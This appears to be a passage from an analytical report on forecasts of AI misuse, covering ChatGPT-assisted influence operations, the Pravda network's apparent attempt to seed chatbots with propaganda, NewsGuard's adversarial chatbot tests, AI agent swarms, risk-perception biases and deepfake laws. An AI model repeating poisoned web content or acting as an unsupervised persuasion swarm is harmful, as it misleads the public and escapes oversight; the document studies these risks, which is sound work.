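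A later case comes closer to a controlled comparison. OpenAI's February 2026 report described accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, that used ChatGPT to generate batches of short comments for posting on X and Telegram. Some posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI concluded that AI wasn't the decisive factor and that the popularity of the accounts probably mattered more. The posts weren't identical or randomly assigned to accounts, so a few may have been better. But the use of ChatGPT can't explain a difference this large, because it wrote all of them.

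### Seven journalists who didn't exist

In October 2026 OpenAI reported on an Iranian operation it named Bogus Bylines. The operation invented seven journalists, most of them supposedly American, and placed articles under their names in other people's publications around the world. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) quotes the company's count of "almost 100 articles" in roughly a dozen small to medium outlets, published between July 2025 and October 2026.

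*Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes how the operators gave ChatGPT a draft in English and asked it to assess the draft against a particular outlet's submission guidelines. ChatGPT suggested revisions, and once the operators approved them, it wrote a covering email to the editor. They also had it write a professional biography for one of the journalists, Michael Harrison, who had profiles on Medium, X and Facebook. An editor who looked up a name could find earlier articles and several accounts that seemed to confirm the journalist's identity.

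The *Port St. Joe Star*, a weekly paper in Florida, received a column by another of the seven, Ervin B. Hoskins, from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had sent it articles for years. The publisher, David Adlerstein, found the column thoughtful and didn't check who Hoskins was because he trusted PeaceVoice. PeaceVoice said it hadn't known who Hoskins was either.

A hundred articles in 15 months is fewer than seven a month, which one freelancer could manage, so volume can't have been AI's main contribution here. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher and one of Wack's co-authors, told NPR that the main contribution was language that "looked and felt and read authentic" enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought an Iranian operation would have struggled to produce such language a few years earlier.

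If he is right, the case complicates Simon and Altay's argument that polish adds little because audiences judge a message by its source. Editors judge a message partly by its polish, and in this operation good English helped the operators get theirs published by a better source. AI made distribution easier, an effect few forecasters had described.

It is uncertain how often the model's fluent writing got an article past an editor, because not every outlet had one. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that Hoskins's posts on the progressive American site Daily Kos went into a community section where anyone can publish without review. Middle East Monitor, a British site, ran at least 21 of the articles, about a fifth of the total, so a few receptive outlets may account for much of the success. The operators could also have hired a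 fluent writer. A Russian group exposed in the same OpenAI report recruited researchers in Latin America for a fake think tank. The researchers didn't know whom they were working for, and they seem to have written most of the think tank's original content.

OpenAI rates the reach of such campaigns from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised before he joined the company.

| Operation | How the material reached people | Rating |
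|---|---|---|
| Iranian websites, 2024 | Its own fake news sites and social media accounts | Low 2 |
| Bogus Bylines, comments | Its own social media accounts | 2 |
| IBI, an invented research institute, 2026 | Posts and papers under the institute's name | Low 3 |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | Established outlets | 4 |

The two ratings for Bogus Bylines are the most informative because the same people ran both parts with the same AI model. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that most of the comments got only a few likes, many of them from the operation's own accounts. One of the outlets that carried the articles had nearly two million followers on Facebook.

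However, the scale makes the gap look more precise than it is. It records the kinds of places a story reaches, so a story that crosses from social media into established outlets generally belongs in category 4 whether it has 50 readers there or 50,000. Ratings can also rest on bad information. OpenAI (2025) found that an earlier rating of a Russian operation called Stop News had relied on partnerships with other outlets that were probably fictional. Nobody has measured whether readers of the Hoskins columns changed their minds. Some of the arguments may have been reasonable, but as Mina points out, the articles could mislead readers about who was speaking even when the claims were true.

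A respectable name doesn't always attract an audience. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, IBI's creators gave it supposed expert affiliates and claimed UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied. Most of its posts still got few views. These claimed ties gave IBI credibility but few readers, while the Iranian operators got both from the outlets that published them.

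The widest-reaching operation in OpenAI's records relied even less on AI writing. Its Russian operatives used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their bosses, and made only a minority of their fake material with AI. They claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Peru and to have tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one of the events took place. After a Polish website reported it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering Poland. In some of their reports, though, the operatives took credit for events they hadn't caused.

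In both the Iranian and the Peruvian case, the operators reached their audiences through institutions that trusted a false identity. PeaceVoice responded by tightening its rules on AI-generated submissions, which may discourage some imitators. But a person could have written the Hoskins column under the same false name, so a phone call to the author would have been a better test.

### The Pravda network and chatbots

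Some propagandists may not need human readers. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated in early 2025 that the network published more than three million articles a year. Few people visit the sites, which are awkward to use. The organisation suggested that the articles were intended for the software that collects text for language models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

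A developer might include the articles in a model's training data, so that the model learns the false claims. Or a chatbot might search the web to answer a question, find a Pravda page, and repeat its claims. The first problem would be harder to fix, because a developer can block a website from search results much more easily than it can remove something a model has learned.

NewsGuard tested the idea in March 2025. It presented ten chatbots with 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread, each in three ways: as a neutral question, a leading question, and a request from someone who wanted to spread the claim. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about a third of the 450 answers. But only 56 answers (12%) linked to a Pravda site, and the claims had also circulated elsewhere.

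Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) proposed another explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, and only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation. About 8% mentioned Pravda sites, often to warn that a claim was false. Most of these references appeared in answers about obscure claims that reliable sources had barely covered, a gap known as a data void. The researchers concluded that chatbots cite Pravda when they can't find anything better.

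NewsGuard's figure is higher partly because of the questions it chose. It picked claims that the network was known to have pushed, and a third of its prompts invited the chatbot to misbehave. This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but it gives a poor estimate of how often ordinary users encounter them. Alyukov and colleagues used few questions, so their 5% is rough too. Both tests used models that are now several generations old.

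More recent evidence fits the data-void account. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes tests by the Brennan Center, an American legal institute, in which researchers asked six chatbots to endorse common falsehoods about US elections. All six declined, even when pressed. Those falsehoods have been repeated endlessly online, so if sheer repetition were enough to corrupt a chatbot, they should have been among the easiest to get through. Officials and reporters have also debunked them at length, which gives the chatbots plenty of reliable material to draw on. (Developers may have trained the models to take special care over elections, which would produce the same result.)

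Both explanations could be partly right, since the Pravda network may well be trying to fill gaps where good sources are missing, but they lead to different predictions. If volume is the main cause, chatbots should get worse on a subject as Pravda publishes more about it, even where good sources exist. If missing sources are the main cause, one decent fact-check should remove most of the error, however many Pravda pages remain. Researchers could test this by choosing a set of obscure false claims, publishing fact-checks of a random half, and asking the chatbots about all of them before and after. For now, missing sources look like the stronger driver.

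### Swarms

The most serious recent warning is about AI accounts that act together. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, January 2026) describes groups of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories. The agents coordinate towards a shared goal while varying what they write, and adjust to people's reactions with little human supervision. Several of the paper's 22 authors have been sceptical of other alarms about misinformation.

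The strongest version of this argument is about reach and belief, whereas the earlier forecast was about a flood of content. A swarm account could spend a year being helpful in a forum for local parents or football fans, until people there knew it and listened to it. It would then have an audience, which spam accounts and the Iranian commenters lacked. If 30 such accounts gradually adopted the same opinion, members might conclude that most people like them held it, and people often take their views from those around them. The swarm could also test different approaches, as the best campaigns already do, and use the ones that worked across its accounts. And it could hold conversations, which persuade people better than static text.

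Parts of this have happened. In 2025 it emerged that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly run AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than a thousand comments over several months without members noticing, and the researchers' unpublished draft reported that the accounts were more persuasive than human users. But people go to that forum to hear opposing arguments, and the researchers checked the comments before posting them. Mina describes a more sinister example, which Anthropic found in 2026. An operator gave Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and had it imitate his style in conversations with people who didn't know it wasn't him. OpenAI had listed impersonation as a possible misuse in 2019 but hadn't tested it.

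The known covert campaigns still look very different from a swarm. The Chinese operation needed hundreds of staff. A separate China-linked campaign that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 tried to stir up opposition to American data centres, and the company found "no evidence of meaningful breakout beyond its own activity". This is some evidence against the forecast, but it is limited because OpenAI sees only operators who use its models, and a swarm that worked as described would be unusually hard to catch. Operators can also avoid exposing their plans to an AI company if they can run open models on their own computers.

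To confirm the warning, investigators would first have to find a network that AI agents ran for months with little supervision. Its accounts would need real followers gained without buying advertisements, hijacking popular accounts or getting into established outlets. Only the social media platforms have the data to check this reliably, and they would have to share it with outside researchers. Showing an effect on opinion would be harder, because investigators would have to compare the communities the network entered with similar ones it didn't. If they find the accounts and followers but no change in opinion, the forecast will have been wrong about the harm, even though it predicted the technology correctly.

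## Why a vivid mechanism seems the most likely one

Deeptrace reported in 2019 that nearly all the deepfake videos it had counted were pornographic, yet much of the public worry about deepfakes was still about elections. One possible reason is that a fake video of a president on the eve of a vote is easy to picture. Salient-mechanism bias means giving too much weight to the mechanism that is easiest to picture. The term isn't established in psychology, and the bias's role in the AI forecasts is a hypothesis. But the idea draws on several effects that psychologists have studied since the 1970s, some of which have held up better than others.

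### Judging by what comes to mind

In *Availability* (1973), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. They called this mental shortcut the availability heuristic.

In one experiment, people listened to a recording of 39 names. Nineteen belonged to very famous people of one sex and 20 to less famous people of the other. Listeners who tried to write down the names remembered an average of 12.3 of the very famous names and 8.4 of the less famous ones. Another 99 listeners judged whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

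In a better-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or third letter of a word. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. Words that start with K are much easier to think of than words with K in third place, such as "ask".

This result is weaker than it looks. Only eight consonants are more common in third place than in first, so someone who guessed "first" for every consonant would usually be right. Tversky and Kahneman took their five letters from those eight. Later tests with other letters fit a different explanation better, that people overestimate rare things and underestimate common ones whether or not examples come to mind easily.

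People can't recall examples of something that has never happened. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that they instead make up a story that leads to the event, and judge its probability by how easily a plausible story comes to mind. The two researchers also thought that one compelling story could make others harder to think of, and that people tend to imagine one obvious thing changing while everything else stays the same. Someone who pictures far more AI-written posts might therefore forget that each post will get fewer readers.

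These ideas fit the misuse forecasts well but were largely speculation. The paper's ten experiments all involved names, letters and other things the researchers could count.

### Tornadoes, asthma and the newspapers

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues tested availability by asking 111 students in Oregon to compare the frequency of causes of death in the United States, two at a time. They put the same questions to 77 members of the League of Women Voters, whom they considered some of the best-informed people in town.

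Strokes killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes as the more common cause of death. The students also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, though asthma killed about 20 times as many. Participants generally did better when one cause killed at least twice as many people as the other, so they weren't simply guessing. League members picked the right cause slightly more often than students, but they made much the same mistakes.

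The researchers suspected that news coverage had distorted people's estimates. The local paper had reported 9.6 times as many deaths from homicide as from suicide, although suicide was more common. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers told some participants how publicity and memorable details can distort estimates, and asked them to avoid this. These participants' estimates were no more accurate than those of the others.

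For decades, other writers cited the study as proof that dramatic news distorts people's sense of risk. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the original data along with similar data from Germany and Switzerland. In all three countries, the media overreported dramatic causes of death relative to how often they occurred, but only the Americans of the 1970s overestimated dramatic causes relative to quiet ones. Across the three datasets, the results were between five and seven times as likely if drama made no difference to people's estimates as if it did. Most of the other datasets Pachur found, which didn't measure media coverage, showed no such bias either.

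People's estimates did follow the number of deaths they could recall among their family and acquaintances. This still looks like the availability heuristic, but people seem to know that the news is a poor sample and to rely on a better one when they have it.

Forecasters of AI misuse often have only news reports, fiction and their own imagination to judge from. Most adults know someone who has had heart disease, but in 2019 no one had lived through an election decided by a deepfake. Personal experience can also mislead forecasters, as it did when Clark and his colleagues at OpenAI imagined an attacker much like themselves.

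Pachur also studied estimates of frequency, but people may respond differently when they have to act. In the *Exaggerated Risk* experiments, participants decided whether to take precautions against various events. They gave too much weight to events that came easily to mind, even when the researchers had told them the exact probabilities. A minister could therefore know that a deepfake is unlikely to decide an election and still spend too much on preventing it.

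### Why detail makes a story convincing

In experiments published in 1983, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice. They asked which was more probable, that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% of the participants chose the second. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For any two claims,

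P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The conjunction error is judging a more detailed claim to be more likely than a less detailed version of it. Professional forecasters made a version of this error at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates. The invasion made the story more plausible by giving the countries a reason to break off relations, but adding a condition can't make a prediction more likely to come true.

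A misuse forecast may sound more probable when it names a mechanism, because it explains how the harm would happen. But "a fake video released two days before the vote will change the result" can't be more probable than "false information will change the result", which includes fake videos. A forecast with four steps, each 70% likely once the previous ones have happened, has only a 24% chance of coming true.

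Other researchers have reproduced the Linda result many times, but they disagree about what it means. Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most supposed errors of this kind don't break the laws of probability. People may take "probable" to mean "plausible", or assume that "bank teller" means a bank teller who isn't a feminist. When Tversky and Kahneman reworded a similar problem about heart attacks to ask how many of 100 men fitted each description, the share of people who made the error fell from about two-thirds to a quarter.

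The conference result is harder to explain as a misunderstanding, because the forecasters gave numerical probabilities and each group saw only one version of the question. But since no forecaster saw both versions, none of them contradicted himself. The first group may not have thought of an invasion, in which case the detail reminded the second group of a real possibility.

### Causes missing from the list

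The conjunction error helps explain why people overrate a detailed mechanism, but not why they overlook the alternatives. Research on fault trees, which are diagrams that sort the ways a system could fail into branches, does more to explain that. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012), in *Fault Trees*, a reprint of their 1978 paper, showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with branches for the battery, the fuel system and so on, and one for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

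Some participants saw a version without three of the main branches and should have put the missing failures under "all other problems". The students should have raised that category's share from about 8% to 47%, but they raised it only to 14%. Experienced mechanics did better, but still gave it only about half the share they should have. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people thought a branch more important when it appeared as two separate branches.

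Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations for the missing failures. Their results supported availability, the explanation that people don't readily think of causes the tree leaves out. Uncertainty about which branch a cause belonged to made the problem worse.

OpenAI's 2019 list of possible misuses left out junk articles written for advertising money, which Clark later thought might have been the most disruptive use. However, OpenAI didn't say that the list was complete or estimate how likely each misuse was.

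Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general explanation of why the way a question divides up the possibilities changes the answer. In their theory, the probability a person gives to one hypothesis over another is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A, meaning how strong the evidence for A seems to that person. Two descriptions of the same hypothesis can have different support. Dividing a hypothesis into named parts usually raises its total support, because the names remind people of possibilities they had forgotten and draw more attention to those they had only vaguely in mind.

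Suppose someone asks an official which kind of faked media will do the most harm over the next five years, and the official gives political deepfakes a support of 6 and "everything else" a support of 4.

| How the question describes the options (invented figures) | Support for political deepfakes | Support for the alternatives | Probability of political deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political deepfakes or everything else | 6 | 4 | 60% |
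| The same, with everything else divided into sexual abuse, fraud and cheapfakes | 6 | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 | 33% |
| The same, with political deepfakes also divided into fake speeches, cloned-voice calls and fake news reports | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 | 12 | 50% |

The probability falls from 60% to 33% without any new evidence, because the question lists the alternatives. But the last row shows that anyone can push it back up by splitting the other side into parts. The theory describes how people judge, and doesn't establish which of the three answers is correct. Someone who wants a fair answer should at least split all the options in about equal detail.

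The theory also predicts that separate estimates for several possibilities will often add up to more than 100%. Suppose four specialists each compare the harm they study with "everything else". The first gives political deepfakes a 60% chance of doing the most harm, and the others give sexual abuse, fraud and cheapfakes 40% each. The total is 180%, although only one of the four can do the most harm. A government that consulted only the first specialist would have no reason to suspect a problem.

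Researchers have also found this effect in doctors estimating the chances of different diagnoses. Naming only far-fetched examples of a category can instead make the whole category seem less likely, so the effect isn't universal. But it is better supported than the link between headlines and estimates of risk, and training doesn't seem to remove it.

### Thinking that other people are easily fooled

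A forecaster can also go wrong by underestimating the public. Sacha Altay, who later reviewed the forecasts about AI and elections with Felix Simon, studied this with Acerbi. For *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible* (Altay and Acerbi, 2023), they asked 300 people in Britain and 302 in the United States how dangerous they thought misinformation was. They also measured attitudes that might explain the answers, such as dislike of new technology and a belief that the world is dangerous.

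In both countries, the best predictor of worry was the third-person effect, the tendency to think other people are more easily influenced than oneself. Low confidence in strangers mattered more than low confidence in friends and family. In a second pair of surveys, more worried people were also more willing to like and share alarming headlines about misinformation, which would help the worry spread.

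The paper's title says "because", but a survey can't show that a low opinion of other people's judgement causes worry about misinformation. People who worry for other reasons might come to think less of others' judgement as a result.

In the formula H = N × r × b × e, a low opinion of the public raises the forecaster's estimate of b. If 5% of readers believe a false post but the forecaster assumes 50%, the predicted harm is ten times too high. The same mistake wouldn't affect a forecast about fake nudes, which can do harm even when nobody believes them. Underestimating the public could therefore make political deception look worse relative to sexual abuse, even to someone who had thought carefully about both.

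The third-person effect has appeared in many studies. In a conference talk reported on a media researcher's blog (Snurb, 2023), Nicoleta Corbu said she had found it in every country she surveyed, though its strength varied. Knowledge seems to make the effect larger. In Corbu's data, people who knew more about news and politics thought less of others' ability to spot falsehoods. *Cognitive Load, Emotional Asymmetry, and the Third-Person Effect* (2026) found a similar pattern for AI-made health misinformation, where people who knew more about AI saw a bigger gap between themselves and others.

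Some of them may be right, since people who know a lot about AI could well be better than average at spotting its mistakes. A forecaster is wrong only if they overestimate how gullible the public is. These surveys didn't test professional forecasters, so they give only indirect evidence about experts.

### When ease of recall is a good guide

Relying on what comes to mind is often sensible. Tversky and Kahneman called availability "an ecologically valid clue", meaning that in everyday life common things are usually easier to remember. A security officer who can remember 20 phishing attacks and no drone attacks is probably right to spend more on email filters than on drone defenses.

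The condition for this to work is fairly simple:

remembered A / remembered B = (cases of A / cases of B) × (chance of remembering a case of A / chance of remembering a case of B)

If a person is equally likely to hear about and remember both kinds of case, the last ratio is 1 and judging from memory gives the right answer. In the Oregon newspaper, the ratio was far from 1. Suicide killed about 1.3 times as many Americans as homicide, but the paper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides. Relative to the national death rates, a homicide was therefore about 12.5 times as likely as a suicide to appear in the paper. Readers who went by the number of reports would have wrongly concluded that homicide killed more people.

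The gap could easily be larger for deepfakes. A fake video of a presidential candidate makes the news because of who it shows, but outsiders may never hear about a fake nude in a school group chat. How easily people recall a kind of case is not a useful guide to how common it is when publicity or secrecy makes some kinds much more likely to reach them than others.

When there are no past cases to recall, people have to judge how likely a story is by how easily they can imagine it. That may depend mostly on how simple the story is and how often they have heard it. Memory is also a poor guide when conditions are changing fast. Anyone who judged AI-made political advertising by the handful of examples from 2024 would have badly underestimated its use in the 2026 midterms.

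Tversky and Kahneman quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains seemed to treat recent floods as the worst that could happen. They prepared badly because they couldn't imagine a bigger one. A vivid forecast of a larger flood would have been a useful correction, so forecasters can't fix salient-mechanism bias by ignoring every danger that hasn't happened yet.

### From the laboratory to the forecasts

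Neglect of missing branches is the most promising of these effects for explaining the errors in AI misuse forecasts. It concerns the choice between rival causes, more than one study has found it, and experienced mechanics showed it when judging their own subject. The argument from news coverage is much weaker, given Pachur's results.

The experiments show that people can make these mistakes, but not that the people who warned about AI did. Someone who thinks election deepfakes are unlikely might still publish a warning about them because the damage would be severe and preparation takes years. Newspapers and funders may also prefer dramatic scenarios, in which case the public would hear mostly about those even if every researcher had a balanced view.

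Availability bias can also mislead critics of the forecasts. People easily remember a vivid prediction that failed, but few remember a dull one that failed or notice when a vivid one comes true. Anyone who judges vivid forecasts by the famous failures may overestimate how often they are wrong.

Researchers could test the hypothesis by asking AI policy specialists to estimate each cause's share of the harm from faked media over the next two years. Half of them, chosen at random, would see "political deepfakes" and "everything else", and the other half would see "political deepfakes" and each alternative by name. If the first group gave political deepfakes a much larger share, that would show that these specialists are prone to the error. After two years, the researchers would have to compare both sets of answers with the recorded harms, because the longer list might change people's estimates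 without making them more accurate.

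## How money, research and law follow the vivid mechanism

One person's overestimate of a risk does little damage until other people share it. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how an overestimate can spread. In an availability cascade, people voice a worry, others then recall it more easily and find it more plausible, and so more people voice it. A striking event usually starts the process.

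Kuran, an economist, and Sunstein, a legal scholar, thought people go along with a dominant view for two reasons. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a subject adopt what others seem to believe. In a reputational cascade, people repeat that view to win approval or avoid blame, whatever they privately think.

An informational cascade can form even when everyone reasons well. Suppose 20 officials say in turn whether deepfakes are the main threat to an election. Yes and no are equally likely at the start, and each official has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. If the first two say yes, a third whose own evidence points to no should still say yes, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position. All 20 may therefore say yes because of two people's evidence, and if the true answer is no, the first two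 will both be wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Someone who treated the 20 opinions as independent would think such an error almost impossible.

The World Economic Forum's 2024 ranking, which put misinformation and disinformation first among 34 risks for the next two years, may partly result from this process. The Forum asked about 1,500 people in business, government, universities and civil society to rate how severe each risk would be. The ranking therefore measures what well-placed people worried about and isn't an estimate from recorded incidents. It also covers all false information, although Raza describes it as a ranking of AI-driven misinformation. Some respondents may have rated the risk highly because they had read a lot about election deepfakes, and news of the ranking then gave other people a reason to worry. But respondents may also have been thinking of wartime propaganda or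 false health advice, which had already caused trouble without AI.

### Who gains from the attention

Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start a cascade "availability entrepreneurs". Their examples include companies that publicise enormous damages awards to build support for limiting lawsuits, and environmental groups that publicise apparent disasters to get tighter regulation. The label doesn't imply dishonesty, since the motives can be selfish, altruistic or both.

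Companies that sell AI advertising have an obvious reason to show off its most striking uses. *Inside the New AI Slop Era of Texas Politics* (Shamy, 2026) describes an ad for Senator John Cornyn in which a deepfake of his rival Wesley Hunt parades a Pomeranian. The consultancy FP1 Strategies said it made the video in one day, and the ad won four Reed Awards, which are among the industry's main prizes. A study for the American Association of Political Consultants found that most consultants were using AI to speed up research and do mundane tasks. The public hears much less about these uses because they don't win awards.

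Companies that sell deepfake detection can also profit from alarm, but the alarm they raise isn't always about politics. Deeptrace's 2019 count, for example, drew attention to pornography.

News coverage can help the people who make deepfakes. In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), which campaigns for Republican Senate candidates, released an 85-second deepfake of James Talarico. In *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*, Dale wrote for CNN that the committee saw little downside to such ads because outrage and news stories only bring them more attention. Sarah Kreps told him that once one campaign demonstrates a tactic, others adopt it to avoid falling behind. Publicity may therefore spread the misuse as well as concern about it.

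Raza argues that news coverage also influences what gets researched. A fake video of a head of state leads to international headlines, hearings and calls for research proposals, while sexual deepfakes and voice fraud mostly reach the public as totals in periodic reports. This is plausible, but Raza didn't count news stories, and two sexual deepfake cases, the South Korean school scandal and the Grok episode, made international news.

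Campaign groups use striking cases to press for laws. After the Talarico ad, Common Dreams' *'This Should Be Illegal'* (2026) quoted Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, an American consumer group, calling political deepfakes "a profound threat to our democracy". Public Citizen's *Tracker* of state election laws opens with the familiar scenario of a fake released "days or hours before an election with no time to debunk it". The group also tracks laws on intimate deepfakes.

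Politicians have a personal stake because they could be the next target. Talarico, a Texas House member who later ran for the Senate, proposed *H.B. No. 2795*, which would have made the state's ban on election deepfakes apply year-round from September 2025. The legislature left the ban's time limit in place, and six months later he became a target. Legislators can more easily imagine themselves in a fake campaign video than in a fake nude passed around a school. But some politicians benefit from deepfakes of their opponents, which gives them a reason to resist a ban.

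### The pull of an accepted benchmark

Academics usually show that a new deepfake detector is better than older ones by testing it on a benchmark, a shared set of test data on which many methods already have scores. Those who use FaceForensics++, a benchmark from 2019, can compare their results with existing scores. Someone who tests a detector on scam calls must first build the test and then convince reviewers that it is sound.

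Raza calls the result benchmark inheritance. Newer benchmarks contained better fakes but kept the same basic task of deciding whether a recording of someone's face is real. This resembles a reputational cascade within one profession, since a researcher may privately think another problem matters more but still choose the one reviewers will recognise.

To see where the effort had gone, Raza ran 40 keyword searches on OpenAlex, a database of academic work, and got 13,159 records. Filters for relevance, quality, citations and duplicates left 3,124 papers from 2017 to 2025. Raza then narrowed these to 438 by keeping only papers from major venues, mostly in machine learning, computer vision, signal processing and multimedia, and preprints with at least five citations.

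A program scored each paper's title and abstract against weighted lists of keywords, and put the paper in the category with the highest score. Forty-nine papers, such as surveys and work on watermarking, didn't address a particular threat. Raza sorted the other 389, and 13 widely cited benchmarks, as follows:

| Threat | Papers | Share of the 389 | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face video of public figures | 276 | 71.0% | 10 |
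| Audio and cloned voices | 111 | 28.5% | 3 |
| Intimate imagery made by peers | 1 | 0.3% | 0 |
| Fakes passed on through private messages | 1 | 0.3% | 0 |
| Live calls and streams | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Even the audio papers mostly tested recordings, not live phone calls like those that fraudsters make.

Raza didn't have people label a sample of the papers by hand, so the program's error rate is unknown. Two precautions partly make up for this. The program broke ties in favour of the neglected categories, and it flagged 7.8% of its decisions, about 34 papers, as low-confidence. Even if all 34 were wrongly in the public-figure category, that category would still contain 242 of the 389 papers, or 62%. Raza's own worst case is lower, at about half. But neither precaution would catch a consistent bias. The program adds up points for matching keywords, and the public-figure category has the most keywords,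 so it could get the highest score for many papers without a tie.

The audit also includes very little from conferences on computer security and on how people use technology, where Raza acknowledges that work on victims and platforms is more likely to appear. Its finding of only one paper on peer-made intimate imagery therefore applies to mainstream machine learning, not to all academic work on the subject.

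The "public figure" label is loose. Raza describes only two of the ten benchmarks in that category, FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF, as showing public figures or celebrities, and at least three others used actors. The audit is good evidence that researchers concentrated on recorded faces, but weaker evidence that they did so out of worry about elections.

Raza looked for evidence that detectors built for face swaps also catch face-swapped pornography and found none. If they did, the imbalance would matter less. No paper in the audit trained a detector on the standard face benchmarks and then tested it on intimate imagery, private messages or live calls. Detectors often did much worse even when tested on a different set of face videos.

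Limited access to data is a strong alternative to vividness as an explanation for the imbalance. Researchers can share videos of consenting actors but not nude images of victims, and they can't collect AI-made images of child abuse at all. Phone companies and police hold most recordings of scam calls. Even if researchers ranked the harms perfectly, they would probably still publish more papers about faces. But the lack of data can't explain everything. Researchers could test detectors on fake phone calls staged with volunteers, yet the audit found no papers on live calls.

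### A law for the last 30 days

Texas passed one of the first laws against election deepfakes in June 2019. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* mentions "growing concern" about fake videos but cites no incident. The Legislature's *S.B. No. 751* makes it a crime to make a deepfake video to injure a candidate or influence an election and have it published within 30 days of the vote. The law defines a deepfake video as one made with intent to deceive. The maximum penalty is a year in jail.

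The law closely matches the story of a fake video released on the eve of an election. It doesn't mention audio, so it probably wouldn't cover a recording like the one in Slovakia or calls like those in New Hampshire, even if they came out the day before a vote.

The law also didn't cover the NRSC's Talarico ad because of the time limit, as the committee released the ad almost eight months before the general election. In the ad, an AI-made Talarico read out the real Talarico's old posts and added invented remarks, such as "oh, this one is so touching". Even without the limit, prosecutors would have had to prove an intent to deceive. The words "AI GENERATED" were on screen almost throughout, but in type so small and faint that Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, missed them when he first watched the ad.

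Leggio (2026), in *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads*, reports that Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor, complained to the police that September about two AI videos of her posted by Patrick, the Republican incumbent. Patrick's campaign replied that the videos were obvious parodies and that it had published nothing within 30 days of the election. Goodwin pointed out that early voting would begin on 19 October, exactly 30 days after she filed her complaint. The case could therefore depend on whether an "election" starts with early voting or on election day. The videos disappeared from Patrick's account the day after she filed.

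Other states also set time limits. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) found them in 18 of the 28 states that had political deepfake laws that July. Legislators may have had a better reason for them than the eve-of-election story, since courts are more likely to accept a narrow restriction on political speech than a broad one. A campaign can still avoid the Texas law by attacking early, which also gives it more time to repeat the message.

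### Intimate imagery laws spread further

Laws on sexual deepfakes came as early as laws on election deepfakes and had spread to more states by the end of 2021, which suggests that legislators weren't simply following the fear of election deepfakes. Virginia banned sexual deepfakes in 2019 by adding them to its "revenge porn" law, according to MultiState's *States Address the Alarming Proliferation of Nonconsensual Sexual Deepfakes*. California passed laws of both kinds that year. Hawaii and Georgia had also passed laws on sexual deepfakes by the end of 2021, when only Texas and California had laws on election deepfakes.

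The rush came later. Ryan (2026), in *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*, reports that 87% of state deepfake laws date from 2024 or afterwards. Ballotpedia's counts show sexual deepfake laws staying well ahead:

| Date | States with political deepfake laws | States with sexual deepfake laws |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 21 | 32 |
| July 2025 | 28 | 45 |
| January 2026 | 28 | 46 |
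| July 2026 | 33 | 48 |

These totals include some laws that courts have blocked or that have expired. In the first half of 2025, states passed 42 laws on sexual deepfakes and eight on political ones.

Congress also dealt with intimate imagery first, and has passed no equivalent law on election deepfakes. President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025. The act made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, according to MultiState's *Congress Follows the States in Criminalizing Sexual Deepfakes*. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, as Biometric Update's *Congress, states crack down on AI sexual deepfakes* reports, and the Federal Trade Commission can enforce this.

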